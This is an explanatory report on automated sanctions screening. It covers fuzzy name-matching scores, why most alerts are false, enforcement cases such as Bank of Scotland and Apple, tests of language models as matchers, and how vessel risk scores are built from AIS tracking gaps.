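# Automated risk scores in sanctions screening: false alerts, over-reliance by analysts, and limits on their use

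## What sanctions screening is and who decides on an alert

Sanctions screening means checking customers, payments and ships against official lists of people, companies and vessels that the law forbids firms to do business with. Banks, insurers, commodity traders and shipping firms all do it. Software first compares each name with the lists, scores the comparison, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold the firm has chosen. An analyst at the firm then decides whether the customer or ship in the alert is the one on the list. The firm must stop the business if it is; otherwise, the analyst closes the alert (the usual word is "discounts") and the business goes ahead.

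No official takes part in that decision. Governments write the lists and punish firms that breach sanctions, but a private company and its staff decide how to handle each alert. A firm can sometimes ask for a licence to do what would otherwise be a breach, but only if it notices the problem first. In Britain, it applies to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), a part of the Treasury.

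### The lists and what they forbid

Four issuers of sanctions lists matter most for international trade. The United Nations Security Council lists parties, and member states write its listings into their own law. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The Council of the European Union adopts listings and publishes them in the EU's Official Journal. The United Kingdom has kept a single UK Sanctions List since 28 January 2026, when it stopped updating a second, overlapping list, according to Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance And Enforcement Update* (2026).

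Listing a person or company usually leads to an asset freeze. OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?*, a short guide for businesses, describes this as a ban on dealing with the listed party's funds or economic resources and on making funds or economic resources available to that party. A bank that holds a listed man's savings must not let him withdraw them, and a company that owes him money must not pay him. The ban also covers entities he owns or controls. British people and companies must comply anywhere in the world, and everyone else must comply while they are in the UK or doing business there.

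Sanctions work slightly differently for ships. When the EU lists a ship, it closes EU ports to it and bans financing, technical assistance and other services for it, according to Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*. Under US rules, a ship that isn't on any list can also be subject to a freeze if listed parties own half of it or more. Over 1,800 ships are under US sanctions, including those with sanctioned owners or operators, according to a late 2025 overview on the legal site Mondaq.

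Sanctions lists are long and they change. On 12 October 2026 the EU added 1,569 companies and executives, according to PortNews' *EU blacklists Russian shipyards in record sanctions expansion* (2026). Defence24's *New sanctions on Russia* puts the EU's list under its Ukraine regime alone at about 4,500 people and entities. Names are also removed, and Henderson (2026), in *The new sanctions off-ramp*, describes a recent run of ships leaving the American, European and British lists. Firms screen their existing customers repeatedly because a customer may be sanctioned within days of passing a check.

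Complying with one sanctions regime does not ensure compliance with another. OFSI warns that a transaction that complies with British law can still fail because a correspondent bank (one that handles payments on another bank's behalf) must obey different sanctions and will not process it.

### Strict liability

Civil penalties for sanctions breaches in the United States and the United Kingdom are based on strict liability, which means that a firm can owe a penalty even if it did not know about the breach and had no reasonable cause to suspect one. The UK adopted this standard on 15 June 2022. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) discusses a case in which OFSI penalised payments to a sanctioned entity but did not treat earlier payments to the same entity as breaches, because they came before that date. What the firm knew and intended still affects the size of the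 fine, as Ropes & Gray's *OFSI Updates Transparency Incentives and Strategic Focus in Sanctions Enforcement* explains.

In February 2023, a former Russian politician under UK sanctions opened an account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland, with a British passport. The spelling of his name on the passport differed from the sanctions list by a few characters and left out his middle name. According to *OFSI Fines The Bank Of Scotland For Sanctions Breach* (Ruck, 2026), the screening software raised no sanctions alert. A separate check for politically exposed persons (politicians, officials and the like) did raise an alert, but a member of staff wrongly concluded that he had been removed from both the UK and EU sanctions lists, when he had been removed only from the EU's. The bank processed 24 payments worth about £77,000. OFSI halved the £320,000 fine because the bank had reported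 itself.

So the penalty was twice the money involved, for a spelling difference and one person's mistake. Larger failures can bring larger fines. In August 2026 OFSI fined the London branch of Citibank £4.73 million. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) attributes the breaches partly to slow review and escalation of alerts during the rush of Russian listings in 2022.

A false alert, by contrast, carries no sanctions penalty, but it takes up an analyst's time and delays the customer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewing one alert costs a bank £20 and that a miss costs it £160,000, as one cost Bank of Scotland. Review then pays for itself if at least one alert in 8,000 is a true match. This calculation is crude because some misses never come to light, OFSI can publish the details of a breach as well as impose a fine, and the analyst may get the true match wrong, as happened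 at Halifax. Still, a firm under strict liability has good reason to set its threshold low and put up with the false alerts.

### List matching and behavioural scoring

Everything so far concerns list matching, where the question is whether the flagged party is the one on the list. That question has a definite answer, though it can be tedious to find. A date or place of birth will normally settle whether someone like the Halifax customer is the man on the list.

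A ship's IMO number identifies it better than its name does. This seven-digit number, issued under the International Maritime Organization, stays with the ship from its building to its scrapping, whatever its name, flag or owner. (Companies have IMO numbers too, as OpenSanctions' *Targeting the shadow fleet* (2025) points out, so the number has to be the ship's and not its manager's.) Names are much less reliable. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Change, Divergence & Evasion* examined the 170 ships that the US, the EU and the UK had all listed over Russia by late April 2026, and found 60 of them sailing under a name that none of the lists carried. One tanker is *Akkord* on the EU's list, *Hai II* on OFAC's and *Lauryn* on the UK's, with the same IMO number on all three. Generic names also cause false alerts, because a search for "Maria" brings up many ships that are not sanctioned. LexisNexis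 sells screening tools and so has an interest in showing that names are unreliable, but the point is sound. It adds that trade documents may not give the IMO number unless somebody insists on it.

Behavioural scoring instead assesses whether a ship behaves like a sanctions evader. It relies mostly on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Software searches these broadcasts for patterns that the authorities associate with evasion. Mondaq's overview gives the American list of red flags, which includes disabled or manipulated AIS, ship-to-ship cargo transfers, irregular voyages and frequent changes of name or flag. The software then grades or ranks the ship based on what it finds.

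Firms want such a score because a list match comes too late for some purposes. A ship may carry forbidden oil for months before any government lists it. Nor can a buyer learn where fuel came from by checking a list of ships. LexisNexis cites an India-listed company that agreed in 2026 to pay OFAC $275 million over fuel that turned out to be Iranian. Since July 2026, a ship that refuels or tows an EU-listed vessel, or transfers cargo with one, may be listed too, according to Reed Smith's *EU's 21st sanctions package*. An insurer considering next year's cover therefore has reason to check which vessels a ship deals with.

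A high score does not establish that a ship has done anything wrong. FleetLeaks' *Sanctioned & Suspect Vessels* is a public tracker of ships linked to Russian sanctions, and the site also ranks vessels by their AIS record. In FleetLeaks' vessel profile of 15 September 2026, one tanker ranked ninth among 3,343 monitored ships. Over 90 days the site had logged 340 episodes of loitering, 34 close approaches to other ships and three AIS gaps (periods without any received broadcast). The same page marks the tanker "Not Sanctioned". It may have been doing something illicit, but it had also spent much of its time in a recognised transfer area off Sicily, where tankers on lawful business also loiter and lie alongside other ships. In *Beyond Sanctions Lists*, a piece sponsored by the compliance-software firm where he works, Grigoras (2026) concedes that ship-to-ship transfer is a legitimate practice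 and that working out whether a vessel has dealt with sanctioned ships is much harder than looking the vessel up on a list.

The legal position also differs, because a confirmed match with a listed party obliges the firm to stop, while a bad behavioural score on an unlisted ship creates no ban by itself and leaves the firm to decide whether it wants the business. OFAC needs "reasonable cause to believe" before it can list a vessel, as gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures, and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* notes, and seizing one takes much more evidence.

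### The shadow fleet and the count of listed ships

Most of these ships belong to the shadow fleet, a group of tankers that carry sanctioned oil under obscured ownership. They are often old and often lack mainstream insurance. According to RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, North Korea and Iran used such ships long before Russia did. The fleet grew quickly after December 2022, when Western governments barred their companies from helping to ship Russian crude sold above a set price.

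The shadow fleet has no official definition, according to Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*, so estimates of its size vary. The article cites a shipbroker's figure of 1,140 oil tankers in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's total. KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) counts 862, but includes only tankers that have carried Russian oil under the price cap without links to the G7 countries and their partners. Ukrainian military intelligence lists 1,488 vessels in its register, War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, which also includes ships that carry weapons or stolen Ukrainian produce. These figures do not really conflict, because each source defines the fleet differently.

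The EU had 673 ships on its Russia sanctions list after July 2026, according to *21st package of sanctions*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (Brooks and Harris, 2026) gives 621 for the UK and 216 for the United States, which has added no Russian shadow-fleet ships since the Biden administration ended. It finds only 178 ships on all three lists. Another 395 are on the EU and UK lists but not the US list, so the EU and UK mostly agree with each other and differ mainly from the United States.

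LexisNexis puts the share of ships on all three lists at 10.2%, which is too low because it divides 170 ships by 1,674, a total that counts a ship once for every list it appears on. Counting each ship once gives a total of about 937 and an overlap of 18%, which is still small. By the same figures, 238 of the 448 OFAC ships appear on neither European list. The American number is higher here because LexisNexis includes every vessel under a Russia-related programme.

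A screening firm needs to know which authorities have sanctioned a ship, because their lists differ. The Insider's *At least 11 Russian "shadow fleet" ships passed through the English Channel* (2026) tracked eleven tankers through the Channel in June 2026, all of which Ukrainian intelligence assigns to the shadow fleet. Five were under Western sanctions, three were under Ukrainian sanctions only, and three were under none. KSE Institute finds that 279 of its 862 tankers are on none of the six Western lists it checked. It does not treat all 279 as evaders that the authorities missed, because some have been scrapped, some have returned to ordinary trade, and others have carried no Russian oil for a year.

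### Hits, misses and two different error rates

Screening has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a hypothetical bank that screens 100,000 customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list.

| | Software raises an alert | Software raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed customer** | Hit: 9 | Miss: 1 |
| **Innocent customer** | False alert: 491 | Correct clearance: 99,499 |

An analyst can turn a hit in the top row into a miss by wrongly closing an alert on a listed customer. The law then treats the firm as if the software had raised no alert. The Bank of Scotland case included both kinds of miss.

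People often run together two measures of error that this table keeps apart. The *false-alert share* is the proportion of alerts that are false:

false alerts ÷ (false alerts + hits) = 491 ÷ 500 = 98.2%

The *false positive rate* is the proportion of innocent customers who set off an alert:

false alerts ÷ (false alerts + correct clearances) = 491 ÷ 99,990 = 0.49%

Both figures describe the same system on the same day. A vendor can advertise the 0.5% figure while the bank's analysts complain about the 98% figure, and both are right. When people in the industry cite "95% false positives", they nearly always mean the false-alert share: 95% of alerts are false, not that the software flags 95% of innocent customers.

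To fill in such a table, someone has to know which row each case belongs in. This is usually possible for list matching, given a birth date or an IMO number and some time to check, but often impossible for behavioural scoring. To classify the ninth-ranked tanker, for example, someone would have to find out what it loaded, from whom, and who was paid, and AIS broadcasts do not include this information.

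## How names are scored and why most alerts are false

A bank's record of a customer and the sanctions-list entry for the same person often differ by a few letters. Clerks abbreviate, passports leave out middle names, and many Russian and Arabic names have several accepted spellings in English. Screening software therefore uses fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are without requiring an exact match. Before scoring, the software cleans up the text and selects the list entries worth comparing.

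### From raw text to a score

Tidying, or normalisation, removes differences that carry no meaning. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a working paper by two US Federal Reserve staff members, Allen and Hatfield (2025) describe a typical routine. They convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation and surplus spaces, and expand common abbreviations, so that "ltd" becomes "limited" and "rd" becomes "road". They made 17 such replacements for company names and 37 for street addresses. These replacements can introduce errors. For example, a rule that turns "st" into "street" will change St. Mary's Lane to Street Mary's Lane. Normalisation also works less well on names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists.

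The software then has to select which pairs to compare. A bank with a million customers and a list of 4,500 names has 4.5 billion possible pairs, almost none of which are matches. The usual solution is blocking, which discards unlikely pairs before scoring. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, describe how this works at OpenSanctions, a database that merges public sanctions lists and other watchlists. Its software indexes short runs of letters from every name, along with passport, tax and phone numbers, and compares two records only if they share an indexed feature. If blocking discards a true match, the software never scores that pair, so lowering the threshold can't recover it.

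Several measures of similarity are in common use, and most run from 0 to 100. *Edit distance* (also called Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. To convert it into a score, the software divides the number of edits by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from one:

score = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of longer string)

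*Jaro-Winkler* counts the characters that both strings contain in roughly the same place and adds a bonus if the strings begin alike. *Token set* compares whole words in any order and gives full credit for the words that two names share.

"SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are two ways of writing the name of a Slovenian software company, where the suffix is the equivalent of "Ltd". The first has seven characters, including the space, and the second has ten. A computer treats "D" and "d" as different characters, so changing the first into the second takes six edits: three substitutions and three insertions. The edit-distance score is 100 × (1 − 6/10) = 40.

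For Jaro-Winkler, the two strings have four characters in common: the letters of "SIS" and the space. That is 4/7 of the first string and 4/10 of the second, and all four come in the same order, which counts as 1. The average of the three numbers is 0.657, or 65.7 out of 100. The bonus closes a tenth of the remaining gap for each shared opening character, up to four, which gives 65.7 + 0.4 × 34.3 = 79.4. (Some programs award the bonus only above a base score of 70, and would leave this pair at 66.)

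Normalising the text first changes both scores a good deal:

| Treatment before scoring | Edit distance | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 79 |
| Lower case | 70 | 94 |
| Lower case, full stops replaced by spaces | 78 | 96 |
| Lower case, full stops deleted | 100 | 100 |

With a threshold of 80, edit distance finds the company only if the software deletes the full stops. If the software replaces them with spaces, the pair scores two points below the threshold. Jaro-Winkler finds the company even if the software only converts the names to lower case.

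Token set has the opposite weakness. Davies' consultancy paper *Modernizing and Strengthening Sanctions Operations via Secondary Sanctions Screening* gives the example of a customer called Mohammad Fayez, born in 1990 and living in New York, who scores 100% against a listed man called Mohammad Fayez Barakat, born in 1969 and living in Lebanon. Token set produces this score because every word in the customer's name also appears in the listed man's name. Edit distance gives the same pair only 64%, because it counts the missing surname and the space before it as eight edits in 22 characters.

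Edit distance works poorly on long strings, where a small difference hardly affects the score. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes two Austrian records for deputy members of a municipal council, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns, which are different villages. The job titles are long and identical except for the village name. OpenSanctions' matcher scored the pair at 0.97 out of 1, and plain edit distance would give 96 out of 100.

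Screening systems often combine measures because each makes different errors. According to Allen and Hatfield, OFAC's public search tool uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and an algorithm that compares how names sound. The best fuzzy method in their tests was a weighted ratio, which runs several measures chosen by the relative length of the strings, applies small penalties, and keeps the highest score. They treat thresholds between 80 and 95 as realistic.

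### Two listed parties that software missed

The Slovenian company comes from a real case. OFAC listed SIS and its majority owner as drug traffickers in February 2015. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store, and Apple checked its app developers against the new entries the same day but found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later blamed its screening tool, which had failed to match the upper-case name in Apple's records with the lower-case name on the list. Going by the table above, the full stops may have mattered as much as the capitals, though OFAC does not give the tool's settings.

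Apple could also have caught this through the address in its records, which matched the one on the list. It had the owner's full name too, but as the "account administrator", and it screened only people entered as "developers". Apple found the match two years later, after improving its screening tool, but kept paying a second company that had taken over some of the apps. It made 47 payments in all and settled for $466,912. OFAC concluded that firms should screen against everything in a list entry, including addresses, and not only the name. A year earlier, OFAC had penalised Cobham Holdings after a screening check on a listed party also found no match (Report on Supply Chain Compliance, 2020).

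Transliteration was the main issue in the Bank of Scotland case, in which a sanctioned Russian politician opened an account at Halifax. OFSI's penalty notice does not give the two spellings, but it describes the differences. The passport had one changed character and one extra character in the forename, no middle name, and one changed character in the surname, all common variations when Russian names are written in English. To see the effect on a score, take an invented example in which the list has "Yuri Petrovich Maykov" and the passport has "Iurii Maikov". With both names in lower case, edit distance gives a score of 48. If the software ignores the middle name, three edits remain in 12 characters and the score rises to 75, still below a threshold of 80.

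The bank had bought a commercial list of politically exposed persons, and the customer's own spelling of his name matched an entry on it the day after he opened the account. But the bank had not bought a commercial list for sanctions screening, and it did not copy that spelling into its sanctions screening system. OFSI counted this against the bank, though no rule obliges firms to buy commercial lists.

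Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived after 20 February 2023, when a member of staff identified the customer but misread his status. Better review would have prevented nearly all of the breach, and better matching would have prevented all of it. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) accordingly tells firms to test their software on spelling variants and to make sure staff know when and to whom to escalate a concern.

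Apple and Bank of Scotland could both have avoided their mistakes without lowering the threshold. Deleting full stops would have raised the score of Apple's pair to 100, and adding the known variant to the sanctions list would have done the same for Bank of Scotland's. These fixes add few false alerts because they raise the scores of particular true matches and leave most other scores unchanged. A lower threshold triggers an alert for every additional pair that scores above it, and almost all of those pairs are false matches.

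### Why rare targets produce false alerts

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 20 of whom are really on a sanctions list. Its software detects 95% of listed customers and wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent ones. Both figures sound respectable. Yet they lead to the following:

true alerts = 95% of 20 = 19

false alerts = 0.2% of 999,980 ≈ 2,000

share of alerts that are true = 19 ÷ 2,019 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the software correctly clears 99.8% of innocent customers. This is because the base rate, the proportion of customers who are listed, is so low. There are 50,000 innocent customers for every listed one, so an error rate of 0.2% produces about 100 false alerts for each listed customer. The same arithmetic applies to ship signals, but with their own base rates.

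In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of listed customers detected and *f* the false positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are true = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

By the formula, half of the alerts would be true matches only if the software raised just 19 false alerts among the 999,980 innocent customers. That is a false positive rate of about 0.002%, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would raise the number of true alerts only from 19 to 20 and leave the share of alerts that are true at about 1%.

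If better software removed 92% of the false alerts and still caught the same 19 customers, about 160 false alerts would remain. Analysts would have 179 alerts to review instead of 2,019, and the share of true alerts would rise to 19 ÷ 179, or roughly 11%. Even after this large improvement, an analyst who expected every alert to be false would still be right about 89% of the time.

### A cost rule for the threshold

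A bank that wants fewer false alerts can raise its threshold, but it will then miss more true matches. The sensible place to stop depends on what each error costs. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing an alert, *m* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the alert is a true match. Reviewing the alert is worthwhile if:

*p* × *m* > *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* ÷ *m*

With the earlier illustrative costs of £20 and £160,000, *r* ÷ *m* is 1 in 8,000.

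When a bank considers lowering its threshold, this rule applies to the extra alerts the change would add, not to all its alerts. In the example above, about one alert in 106 is true, which is far better than one in 8,000. But that figure is an average over all the alerts, and true matches may be much rarer among those just below the present threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would add 4,000 alerts a year, at a cost of £80,000. The change pays for itself only if it catches at least one more listed customer every two years.

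Estimating how many true matches fall just below the threshold would be expensive. The bank could have analysts review a random sample of these pairs, but to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 8,000 is a true match, they would have to review about 24,000 pairs and find none. At £20 each, that would cost £480,000, three times the fine the bank is trying to avoid. A more practical test is to run listed names with known spelling changes through the software and see which ones it catches. This only measures detection of the variants the testers thought of, which may differ from those that appear in passports.

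### Where the figure of 90 to 95% comes from

People who write about screening often repeat that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. The example above gave more than 99%, which raises the question of who counted the alerts behind the 90 to 95% figure.

Davies applies the figure directly to sanctions alerts and attributes it to "a 2025 industry benchmark study" by Alessa, KPMG, Sardine and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Davies's reference list does not give a title for any such joint study. It does include a journal article, a McKinsey article on money laundering, and a white paper from Sardine, which sells screening software.

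Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a vendor's page with the heading "90–95% of Alerts Are Wrong", also cites McKinsey. McKinsey's own claim is narrower. A footnote to its *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* puts false positives at more than 90% of *transaction-monitoring* alerts at most banks. Transaction monitoring searches customers' payments for patterns typical of money laundering, such as a run of cash deposits just below a reporting limit, whereas sanctions screening compares names with a list. Another vendor, SymphonyAI, quotes the research firm Datos Insights for 90–95%, but that figure also concerns money-laundering models.

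The best-known figure about sanctions alerts seems to have started as a rough statement about something else. Most of those who repeat it sell products meant to reduce false alerts. Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) compares a false-alert rate of 90–95% with a rate of about 25% for banks that use Sayari's product. The brief's numbers are also inconsistent. If 9,000 to 9,500 of 10,000 daily alerts are false, 5–10% are genuine, but the same table gives a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 0.75%.

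A few figures cover sanctions screening itself, and they are higher. The European Commission (2022) reported that payment providers rejected 9.4% of cross-border euro instant payments because of sanctions screening, and that 99.8% of those rejections were wrong. An instant payment has to arrive within seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to review it, so an alert tends to lead to a rejection. Instant payments are therefore a rather special case, but the figures come from a public body and concern sanctions alone. EU lawmakers gave no number, but wrote in a recital to the Instant Payment Regulation, quoted in JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, that "the large majority" of flagged transactions turn out not to involve a listed party.

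In 2019, the trade magazine ACAMS Today described one of the ten largest US banks, whose software flagged one in three wire transfers. Reviewers cleared 97% of those, mostly in under two minutes. The magazine does not name the bank, and its claim that the bank is typical of the industry needs more support than one example. The real share of false alerts was probably well above 97%, because if the other 3% were all true matches, one in every hundred of the bank's wire transfers would have involved a sanctioned party, which is implausibly high.

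The base rate also suggests that "90 to 95%" is too low for list matching. If 5 to 10% of the roughly 2,000 alerts in the earlier example were true, the bank would have 100 to 200 sanctioned customers, not 20. The "90 to 95%" figure is a poor guide to any particular bank, and a vendor's promise to improve on it means little unless the vendor has counted the bank's own alerts.

### Language models against fuzzy matching

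Fuzzy matching compares characters without using their meaning, so it cannot recognize that "Int'l" is short for "International", or that 345 East Railway Avenue and 345 West Railway Street are different places. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, can often do both. Allen and Hatfield tested how much this helps.

Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025 and compared each with four other strings: an identical copy, a different entry chosen at random, the same name or address written differently, and a similar-looking but different name or address. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the last two kinds and checked them by hand. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" became "Mellat Ins. Co." as a true match and "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a false one. This gave 2,756 pairs. They asked eight language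 models, one larger and one smaller from each of four developers, to rate every pair from 0 to 100, and ran the fuzzy methods on the same pairs.

On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and found about as many true matches. The comparison is reasonably fair to fuzzy matching, because the weighted ratio was run on normalised text. Normalisation reduced the language models' lead in detection over the average fuzzy method from 40% to about 17%, so much of that lead came from recognising abbreviations that a short table of replacements can also handle. The models kept their advantage on false positives after every such improvement.

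Fuzzy methods gave true and false near-matches similar average scores, so no threshold could separate them well. The language models mostly gave scores close to 0 or 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 made little difference to their results, but it caused the fuzzy methods to miss many true matches.

The larger language models were some 25,000 times slower than the fuzzy methods, taking three minutes on average to score 400 pairs instead of about seven milliseconds. At that rate, one model scoring one pair at a time would need about 64 years for the 4.5 billion pairs mentioned earlier, but only a quarter of an hour for the 2,019 alerts in the base-rate example.

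This suggests using the slow method only where the fast one is inconclusive, as the cascade proposed by Allen and Hatfield does. It gives identical strings a score of 100. For the rest, it computes the weighted ratio and scores a pair 0 if the ratio is below 45 and 100 if it is above 98. Only pairs in between go to a language model. The cascade cut the larger models' average running time for 400 pairs from 180 seconds to 99, with virtually no change in accuracy. With the fastest of the larger models, it took 49 seconds. However, Allen and Hatfield chose the limits of 45 and 98 based on results from their own data, so a bank would have to set its own limits and check them on new cases.

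Half of the study's test pairs were true matches, compared with one customer in 50,000 in the earlier example. The study's precision figures (the share of alerts that are true) are therefore almost no guide to precision at a real bank. The difference does not by itself distort the 92%, which covers only the pairs that did not match. The 11% gain in detection may not carry over to a bank whose software already finds 19 of 20 listed customers, because it has only one more to find.

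The choice of names matters more. Allen and Hatfield left out individuals because comparing transliterated personal names was beyond the scope of their study. They took entries from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, including the United States, Germany and Spain. They therefore did not test cases like the Halifax customer, a Russian man with a respelled name. A pre-registered test of models that clear alerts, covered under "Letting software close alerts", does include Turkish spellings. The models Allen and Hatfield tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be faster or more accurate.

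Every false match in the study involved two strings that differed at least slightly, but many false alerts at a bank involve an innocent customer who has the same name as someone on the list. No comparison of names can tell those two people apart. If half of a bank's false alerts came from exact namesakes, a 92% cut in the other half would reduce the total by only 46%. The figure of 160 remaining false alerts in the earlier example is therefore optimistic.

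### Different people with the same name

Software needs more than a name to tell namesakes apart. Smith and colleagues tested matching on whole records, including birth dates, identity numbers, addresses and relatives where the source lists gave them. Their dataset has 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, each labeled by whether the two records describe the same person, company or ship. Analysts at OpenSanctions judged about two thirds of the pairs, and the labels for the rest follow automatically from those judgments.

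One pair in the dataset is two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national identity numbers, fathers and home towns, but the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions used in production gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1. The matcher weighed identity numbers together with 17 other features, and the mismatch in those numbers was not enough to outweigh what the two records had in common.

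The results below cover two of the language models, including the best performer. Recall is the share of true matches that a method finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 84.46% | 99.42% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 98.78% | 99.11% | 98.95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.11% | 92.05% | 95.45% |

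The F1 scores make the task look easier than it is. In this dataset 76.9% of the pairs are true matches, so labelling every pair a match would give an F1 score of 87.0%. A third of the pairs follow automatically, and all of these are true matches, which raises every method's score. Most of the sources are public, so some may have been in the language models' training data.

The gap in false matches is more informative. The rule-based matcher wrongly accepted about 62% of the pairs that did not match, and GPT-4o about 4%. Both rates are much higher than a bank would see across all its customers, because blocking had already removed the easy pairs, but they show that a model can use a conflicting birth date or identity number to tell two people apart. This is much closer to what an analyst does with an alert than comparing names alone. However, the bank must have those details. If a payment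 message gives only a name, a language model has no more information to use than fuzzy matching does.

The language models did not improve recall. OpenSanctions deliberately sets its rule-based matcher to accept almost anything plausible and leaves analysts to sort out the results. The matcher missed about one true match in 170, and GPT-4o missed about one in 110. Claude Opus 4.5, which had slightly better precision than GPT-4o, missed about one in 13. Smith and colleagues trace the models' errors mainly to names in different alphabets and to small slips in the data, such as a birth date off by one day, which the models treated as proof that two records described different people. Some apparent errors may be the analysts' mistakes, since they also had to judge from incomplete records.

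When misses and false alerts are weighted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 95.45% and the rule-based matcher scores 91.33%. A bank would be unwise to choose on that basis, because a miss does it far more harm than a false alert and the rule-based matcher missed far fewer true matches. OpenSanctions now runs two language models after its name matching, one to propose a decision and the other to look for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person reviews the pair.

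## How vessel risk scores are built from tracking data

Unlike a name match, which compares two written records that an analyst can read, a vessel risk score depends on inferences about what a ship did at sea, often when nobody was watching. Software makes each inference separately, for example that the ship probably switched off its AIS or probably met another tanker, and then combines them into a grade.

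Coastal stations and satellites pick up ships' AIS broadcasts, and data companies combine these broadcasts with satellite images, port records, ownership and flag records, and sanctions lists. S&P Global (2025), one of these companies, lists AIS data, ship particulars, associated parties and compliance markers among its inputs.

Companies rarely publish their full methods, but Bai, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2025), in *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Oil Sanctions*, describe a complete method for scoring crude oil tankers. Even port calls are inferred, using a ship's speed and location. Their software records an arrival when the ship's speed drops below 1 knot and a departure when it rises again. It ignores stays of under three hours and assigns the rest to the nearest port if that port is less than 50 km away. A tanker that anchors for a day 40 km off a Russian port can therefore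 count as having called there.

### AIS gaps and expected reception

Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*, give three basic reasons for an AIS gap. Too many ships may be broadcasting in the same place, the equipment on the ship or at the receiver may be poor, or someone may have switched the transmitter off. The length of a gap isn't enough to tell which of these happened, so software also needs an estimate of how often receivers should have picked up the ship's signal.

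Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, built such an estimate for fishing vessels. They mapped how many messages per vessel satellites received each day in each part of the ocean, and kept only the gaps that met three conditions:

- The gap lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies a lot over shorter periods.
- The ship was more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal waters and the handover from ground stations to satellites.
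- Satellites normally received more than 10 positions a day from a vessel in that area.

They then checked reception just before the gap. Their final rule counts a gap as a suspected switch-off only if at least 14 of the ship's positions were received in the preceding 12 hours. If satellites picked up a ship 20 times in that period and then not at all for a day, someone probably switched its AIS off, whereas a ship picked up only three times may just have a signal that is hard to receive.

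Welch and colleagues chose this rule to limit false positives. On their test set, 86% of the gaps it flagged were intentional, but their published scores imply that it found only about half of the intentional ones. A bank worried about misses might accept more false positives to catch more of them. The 50-mile limit is also awkward for sanctions work because it excludes coastal oil terminals and many of the anchorages where tankers meet. And an intentional switch-off may be innocent. In the same study, for example, tuna boats tended to go silent in waters with many pirate attacks.

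Another approach compares each ship with its own usual reporting pattern. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) sets the threshold for flagging a gap at a constant multiple of the ship's median time between messages while under way, with a minimum so that brief lapses don't count. Suppose the constant is 10 and the minimum is 30 minutes. A ship normally heard every six minutes is then flagged after an hour of silence, and one normally heard every two minutes is flagged after the 30-minute minimum. The method next checks whether other ships went silent at the same time. If they did, the likelier cause is interference with satellite navigation, which can stop AIS position reports even when nobody has switched off the transmitter.

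*Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023) replaces fixed rules with a model that learns from past traffic when a message should have arrived. This is useful for satellite data, where normal gaps in reception can last from a few minutes to several hours.

Once software has found a gap, it can estimate what the ship had time to do. Bai and colleagues take the longest 1% of intervals between each ship's messages, leaving out those during port calls. (Since this is a percentage of each ship's own record, even the most careful ship has some "long" gaps.) They then calculate how fast the ship would have had to travel to visit the nearest port in a sanctioned country and come back:

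required speed = (distance to the port + distance back to where the ship reappeared) ÷ length of gap

score = 1 − share of recorded ship speeds at or below the required speed

Suppose a tanker disappears from tracking data 250 km from an Iranian port and reappears 50 hours later, also 250 km from the port. To reach the port and return in that time, it would have needed to average 10 km/h, or about 5.4 knots. If 30% of recorded speeds are that low or lower, the gap scores 0.7. A 100-hour gap would halve the required speed and raise the score.

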